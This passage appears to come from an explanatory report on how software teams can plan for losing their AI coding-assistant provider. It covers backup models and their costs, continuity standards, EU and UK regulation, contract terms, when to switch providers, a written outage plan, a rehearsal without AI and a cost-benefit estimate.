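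Epoch AI's estimates for the two Memphis sites work out to between $32,000 and $47,000 for each H100's worth of computing power, including the buildings. At that rate, a server with eight H100s would cost roughly $260,000 to $370,000, and a small buyer would probably pay more. If outages cut a ten-person team to 60% of its normal output for 20 working hours a year, the team loses 80 hours of work a year, or 320 over four years. Even if the server recovered all 320 hours, each would cost at least $800.

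Hardly any small team should buy a server just to run a local model during outages. The server would also need someone to install security updates, test new models and keep the agent software compatible. At four hours a month, this upkeep would take 48 hours a year, more than half of what the team of ten loses to outages. A large company could share one server among many teams, or use it every day for work that it can't send to an outside provider.

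A smaller model on a laptop is much cheaper. It would usually write worse code, but it might still explain an error log or find where the shop calculates invoice dates, which could be enough to start an urgent repair.

### Renting an open-weight model

A team can also rent access to an open-weight model from another company. This avoids buying hardware, and several hosts may offer the same model, so the team can change hosts without rewriting its instructions. But the host is another AI provider, with its own outages, limits and rules, and it may use the same cloud as the provider that failed.

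Alternatively, the team can rent a bare server and install the model itself. At an assumed $30 an hour, 20 hours a year would cost $600. Getting the server is difficult when everyone else wants one, and so is loading the model in time. A 500-gigabyte download takes about 67 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, by which time a typical Claude incident would be nearly over. Storing the files with the cloud company beforehand would shorten the wait, but the team would pay for the storage all year.

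| Loss | Another model from the same provider | A second provider | A rented open-weight model | An open-weight model on the team's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model fails, or the provider withdraws it | Usually covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The whole provider fails | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Several providers fail together | Not covered | Uncertain | Only if the host shares nothing with them | Covered |
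| The usual assistant silently gets worse | Sometimes covered | Covered once someone notices | Covered once someone notices | Covered once someone notices |
| The usual provider's price rises or quota runs out | A cheaper model may help | Covered within its own limits | Covered, at the host's price | Covered up to the computer's capacity |
| A government restricts several providers | Not covered | Uncertain | Depends on the host's country and the order | The model still runs, but the law may forbid using it |
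| The code host fails | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Developers can write code but can't merge it |

Unlike other models, a downloaded model doesn't change unless the team changes its files. It can't get worse overnight, although an update to the agent software around it can still cause trouble. But it also falls behind newer models, and a team that never replaces it may end up relying on a two-year-old model during a long withdrawal.

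## How can a company plan for losing its AI provider?

A company can plan for losing its AI provider much as it would plan for a fire in its data centre. It lists its essential activities, decides how long each could stop before the harm became unacceptable, then chooses and tests a fallback for each one. For most short outages, the sensible fallback is to wait. Preparation mainly helps in long outages and withdrawals, which are rarer and much more expensive.

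### Deciding how long each activity can wait

Two widely used guides set out this method. ISO 22301 is the international standard for business continuity, and the US standards agency NIST wrote the *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010) for government computer systems.

Both rely on a business impact analysis, a study of what would happen if each activity stopped and how the harm would grow over time. ISO's *Security and resilience* (2021), a companion guide to this step, lists suppliers among the things to identify and suggests repeating the analysis every year or after a significant change. For a software team, moving from a chatbot to agents that write half the code would surely count as a significant change.

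The analysis sets a maximum tolerable period of disruption for each activity, which BSI (2024), the British standards body, defines as the time it would take for the harm to become unacceptable. In an invented example from NIST, a government office could go 72 hours without processing invoices but only 36 without answering inquiries.

The recovery time objective, the longest interruption that the company plans to accept, has to be shorter than this limit because the delayed work also takes time. If an activity can stop for M hours and people need h hours to do the work by hand, the latest moment to stop waiting for the assistant is

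W = M − h

The online shop's team might arrive at these figures:

| Activity | Longest tolerable delay (M) | Time needed by hand (h) | Latest time to stop waiting (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopening a closed checkout | 1 hour | 1 hour | At once |
| Patching a flaw that attackers are using | 24 hours | 10 hours | After 14 hours |
| Correcting an invoice error | 5 working days | 1 working day | After 4 working days |
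| Building a promised feature | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | After 2 weeks |

The engineer on call should therefore start repairing the checkout by hand even if the provider expects to be back in ten minutes. The other three activities could have waited until service returned in nearly every outage that Anthropic or OpenAI had in 2026.

Under ISO 22301, a company also sets a minimum level of service to maintain during a disruption. The shop's minimum might be one person available at any hour to undo a release, two people who can review changes to payments, and working security scanners.

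NIST prefers preventing harm to recovering from it where a company can afford to, and considers working by hand acceptable mainly for short disruptions. It also warns that a backup site rented to many customers may not have room for them all after a large disaster. A backup AI provider could similarly run short of capacity when a big competitor fails.

The method in these guides is only as good as the company's estimates of M and h. The guides were also written for equipment failures. A team that checks only whether the assistant is running would never activate its plan if the assistant degraded silently, so the plan needs a second trigger, such as a confirmed drop in the team's results on its regular test tasks.

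### What the EU asks of banks

Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has required financial firms in the European Union to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a "critical or important" function. The strategy has to cover a supplier's failure and a decline in the quality of its service, so it should include silent degradation. The firm must identify alternatives, plan how to move to them and test the plan.

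Before signing a contract for such a service, the firm must also consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already has several contracts with that supplier. A bank that buys coding tools from three companies could pass a quick check of this kind even if all three tools run on the same model. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) notes that firms must consider their dependence on the underlying model's developer even when they buy through another company.

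If a bank's engineers can't repair its payment software without AI, their coding assistant probably supports a critical function, even if the bank has classified it as non-critical. A bank whose engineers can make those repairs themselves has a good argument that the assistant doesn't.

### Do regulators oversee AI providers?

As of early December 2026, neither the EU nor the UK directly oversees OpenAI or Anthropic as a critical supplier to the financial sector. EU regulators named 19 such suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. To choose them, the regulators started with the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

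That may change, as officials indicated at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who helps run the oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but Business Quarter reports that there is no timetable. Regulators can inspect a designated supplier, demand information, recommend changes and, in some circumstances, impose penalties.

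Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the UK had designated nine suppliers by 17 November. Four are cloud companies and none is a dedicated AI developer. Google and Microsoft also sell AI models, but the regulators oversee only specific services that matter to the whole financial system, so designating a cloud company doesn't necessarily cover every model it sells. Designated suppliers must run scenario tests, report incidents and assess their own resilience, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

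In April, before any of these designations, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to designate major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). The cloud companies had been designated by July. The case for adding AI developers has grown since. The figure in Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) comes from a survey by two British regulators. In February, members of an advisory group worried that suppliers often change their models at short notice and that financial firms have little control over this, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

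Direct oversight would help a bank learn how well an AI provider prepares for technical faults. It would have helped much less in June, because a regulator in Paris or London can't overrule an American export order. Under both systems, the financial firm remains responsible for its own continuity. Most software companies fall outside these rules, but they can still copy the useful parts: a list of dependencies, a named alternative and a tested way to leave the provider.

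### What a contract can and can't do

Most agreements with AI providers contain broad clauses that let the provider suspend service to comply with regulation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026). The law firm advises customers to find out what remedies they would have. A customer may have none if a government causes the interruption.

An uptime percentage on a status page records past performance. A customer can claim compensation for an outage only if its contract guarantees a level of uptime, and the compensation is usually a credit against a future bill. For example, if a 20-person software team pays $200 a month per person, and its contract returns 10% of the fee in any month with uptime below 99.5%, the team would get $400 back. If a three-day outage cut the team's output to 60% of normal, it would lose 192 hours of work, worth $15,360 at $80 an hour, and the credit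 would cover less than 3% of that loss.

Whether an outage earns credit also depends on how the contract defines downtime. In a 30-day month, 99.5% uptime allows 3.6 hours of downtime. If the contract counted partial outages at 30% of their length, as Anthropic's status page does, a ten-hour partial outage would count as three hours and earn no credit.

Anthropic separately promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but that promise covers the routine replacement of old models and did not help Fable 5's customers in June. A team that gets its model through a code editor or a cloud company should also check which company promised the notice, because its contract may be with the reseller.

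Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. The most valuable would be continued service after termination while the customer moves to another provider. DORA requires contracts for critical functions to include an adequate transition period, so AI providers that want banks as customers have a reason to offer one. But no contract can oblige a provider to keep supplying a model after a government has forbidden it.

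The company using the AI also has duties. Greenberg Traurig points out that some company software automatically switches to a provider's latest model, so a company could be using a restricted model without having chosen it. The firm recommends recording when access stopped and which model was used instead, and checking the company's policies and its promises to customers before sending work to the substitute.

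### Why escrow helps little

Some companies protect themselves against a supplier's collapse through escrow. The supplier leaves a copy of its software with a third party, who gives it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, usually the supplier's bankruptcy.

Software escrow, in which a provider deposits a copy of its software with a third party for release to the customer if the provider stops supplying it, suits an ordinary program much better than a closed AI model. The customer would need the model's files, which are among the provider's most valuable property, so the provider has little reason to deposit them for a subscriber. The customer would also need the provider's software for running the model, and perhaps a server costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. An outage would normally end before the third party had released anything. If the government ordered the model withdrawn,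 the order would probably also stop the third party from releasing it.

The Pentagon had a copy of Claude that Anthropic couldn't switch off, which is better than escrow, but few companies could get that arrangement. Companies that use an open-weight model don't need it, because they can download the model files themselves. Escrow may still be worth considering for a small supplier's ordinary software, such as the gateway that sends requests to different models.

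### How long should a team wait before switching?

Suppose the shop's team now has 20 people who all use one provider's coding agent, and they have tested and approved a second provider as a backup. They work at 60% of normal output without an assistant and at 90% with the backup. Switching to the backup and back takes each person half an hour in total, spent logging in, moving instructions across and picking up half-finished tasks.

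If a is the share of output lost while waiting, b the share lost while using the backup and s the time lost in switching, then switching pays only in outages longer than

T = s / (a − b)

In this example, switching loses less work than waiting only if the outage lasts longer than 0.5 / (0.4 − 0.1) hours, or about 1 hour and 40 minutes. The median incident on the independent list of Anthropic's faults stayed open for 79 minutes, so waiting usually loses less work. In a one-hour outage, the team would lose eight hours of work by waiting and 12 by switching.

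Nobody knows at the start how long an outage will last, so a simple rule is to wait for T and then switch. Computer scientists know this as the solution to the ski-rental problem, in which a beginner has to decide when to stop renting skis and buy them without knowing how many more days they will ski. Under this rule, a developer at the shop never loses more than half an hour beyond what they would have lost if they had known the outage's length in advance. In a three-day outage, the team would lose about 68 hours, compared with 58 if it switched immediately and 192 if it never switched.

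The rule applies to ordinary work. The engineer repairing a closed checkout should use whatever is fastest from the first minute.

### A plan for three losses

The team writes its decisions on one page and keeps a copy that people can read without the provider, the code host or the company login. One person has authority to start the plan, and a named deputy can do it if that person is away.

| | One-hour outage | Three-day outage | Permanent withdrawal with 90 minutes' notice |
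|---|---|---|---|
| Work that continues | Urgent repairs, reviews of waiting changes, and anything people can comfortably do by hand | Urgent repairs and security patches first, then invoices, then small features on the backup | The same order, with larger features returning over about two weeks |
| Changes that wait | Login, payments and customer data, except for urgent repairs | The same, plus large features and agent-written code that nobody can explain | The same, plus unfinished agent work without a usable record |
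| Who reviews | One person, or two for an urgent repair | One person for each change, with help from the backup, and two who know the code for anything sensitive | The same until the backup passes the team's tests |
| Compulsory security checks | All tests, plus the ordinary scans for exposed passwords and libraries with known weaknesses | The same, and from the second day a qualified person or the backup also checks risky changes for flaws | The same, plus a check of the backup's permissions |
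| Return to normal | Check what each interrupted agent had finished, then continue | Return the morning after recovery, scan everything merged meanwhile, and release delayed work gradually | Adopt the backup as the main provider and find a new backup |

During a one-hour outage, the main risk is that someone gets impatient and does something unwise. The plan should therefore remind people not to open personal accounts, reinstall the tool from a search result or turn off a blocked check.

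A three-day outage needs more management. After 1 hour and 40 minutes, the coordinator moves everyone to the backup. If the backup's quota is too small for everyone, the engineer on call and the people working on security get it first, and others take turns. Each afternoon, the coordinator goes through the delayed work and cancels what is no longer worth doing.

Waiting until the next morning to return to the provider protects the team if the service fails again soon after recovering, as OpenAI's did on 25 July. The backup is only 10% slower, so staying on it for another four hours would lose the team eight hours of work in total, while switching back and forth needlessly would lose ten.

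### Ninety minutes to leave

The team would use the notice period to save what it can't recreate later. In the first ten minutes, the coordinator confirms the news on the provider's official pages, since a fake notice would be an easy way to steal people's logins. No one starts new tasks.

For the next 50 minutes, the agents write down what they have finished and what remains, and save their work separately from the main code. Other people ask the assistant to explain parts of the payment and login code that only agents have written. Someone will have to check these explanations later, but even an imperfect one can help a developer who has never seen the code. Another person copies the team's instructions, settings and conversation history.

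In the last half hour, the team stops the agents, cancels their scheduled jobs and changes the merge rules so the missing AI reviewer doesn't block every merge. It then revokes the old provider's keys. If the withdrawal follows a government order, the coordinator also has to make sure no other tool is still sending requests to the forbidden model.

The order of these steps matters because the service may slow down as thousands of other customers do the same. The notice may also come after most people have gone home, or not at all, as Fable 5's customers found in June. So the team should copy its settings and history automatically every night and ask agents to record their progress as they work. It would then lose little except the last-minute explanations.

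### An exercise without AI

A team can test its plan by switching the assistant off. NIST recommends setting clear objectives and success criteria before a test, making the conditions as realistic as possible, and writing a report afterwards with corrections to the plan. It also says people should know their roles well enough to act without consulting the plan.

For the shop, the exercise could take two half-days, a week apart. On the first, ten people chosen at random work without AI while the other ten work normally, and on the second they swap. Everyone gets randomly assigned tasks of similar difficulty. Comparing each person's results with and without AI makes differences in talent matter much less.

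| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Output | Tasks finished in four hours that pass tests the developer hasn't seen |
| Defects | Failures in those tests, plus faults that appear in the following month |
| Review time | Time taken to review prepared changes, and the share of planted faults the reviewer finds |
| Repair time | Time from an alarm to a working checkout on a separate copy of the shop |

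The planted faults matter because a fast review may be a careless one. They also make up for the small number of natural defects 20 people would produce in an afternoon. The coordinator keeps a list of them and makes sure none can reach the real shop.

With so few people, the exercise can detect only large differences. The smallest average change that a paired comparison would find 80% of the time is roughly

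2.8 × σ / √n

where σ is how much the change varies between people and n is the number of people. If output without AI falls by very different amounts for different people, so that σ is 40 percentage points, a team of 20 can detect an average fall of about 25 points. It could tell a fall to 60% from no fall at all, but could easily miss a fall to 90%.

The team should block access to AI tools on its network during the exercise, since some participants in earlier experiments secretly used AI after agreeing not to. Managers shouldn't let people choose their tasks, or they will save the difficult ones for the next day. The checkout repair should exclude the two people who know that code best. If the others can't reopen the shop in the time allowed, the team has found a weakness that its average output would not have shown.

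Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, suggests that a 50% drop in a team's speed without its assistant could indicate gaps in documentation and training, but the drop may also just mean that the assistant is very useful. A better test of the team's preparation is whether people can still make essential repairs in time.

### Does practising without AI preserve skill?

No study appears to have tested whether occasional work without AI keeps developers' skills from fading. Researchers would need to give some developers regular practice working without AI, give others none, and test both groups after a year or more.

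Airline pilots' training, the usual comparison for practising without AI, is a better argument for rehearsing a few essential repairs than for banning AI every Friday. Pilots regularly rehearse emergencies in simulators, including failures of the systems that normally help them fly. They practise specific procedures with an instructor and have to pass checks to keep flying. A developer who spends two afternoons a year writing ordinary code by hand gets far less practice, and on a much wider range of problems.

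The accountants who relearned their work by hand and the programmers who learned a new library without AI both gained from doing the work themselves. But neither case shows how much practice people need to maintain an existing skill. For now, a company should run these exercises to test its plan and treat any benefit to skill as a bonus.

### Is the preparation worth its cost?

For the 20-person shop, preparing saves, on average, about as many working hours as it takes if the chance of permanently losing the provider is one in ten each year. Short outages add almost no reason to prepare, because the team would wait through most of them anyway.

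The calculation compares two teams that permanently lose their AI provider. The team without a backup falls to 60% of normal output and recovers steadily over six weeks, while the team with a tested backup falls to 90% and recovers over two weeks.

| Loss | Hours lost without preparation | Hours lost with it | Assumed chance each year | Average hours saved each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day outage | 192 | 68 | 5% | 6 |
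| Permanent withdrawal | 960 | 80 | 10% | 88 |

The total saving is 94 hours a year. Keeping the plan up to date might take ten hours, and testing the backup for an hour each week would take about 50. The team would lose another 32 hours during the exercise, since 20 people would each work for four hours at 60% of normal output. That comes to 92 hours, not counting the price of the second subscription.

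These estimates depend heavily on the chance of withdrawal, which nobody can estimate well. If it is 5% instead of 10%, the saving falls to 50 hours and the full programme takes more time than it saves. The 10% may well be too high for a company with no government contracts, since the June order removed two of Anthropic's models and left the rest working. Thoughtworks thinks automatic failover could be effective but adds complexity that only some companies will find worthwhile.

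Counting only working hours also leaves out lost sales and security risks. If the shop sells $5,000 of goods an hour and a rehearsed repair reopens the checkout three hours sooner once in five years, the average benefit is $3,000 a year, or about 37 hours of work at $80 an hour. A missed security patch could be far more expensive. But a second provider is one more company that could leak the team's code.

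Whether preparation saves more time than it takes depends more predictably on the size of the team. A team of five would save only about 24 hours a year but spend 60 testing the backup and updating the plan, so it would do better to write the page of rules, save its settings automatically and wait. A company with 200 developers would save about 940 hours a year and spend about 380 on preparation, even if everyone took part in the exercise, provided that they could all share one plan and one backup.
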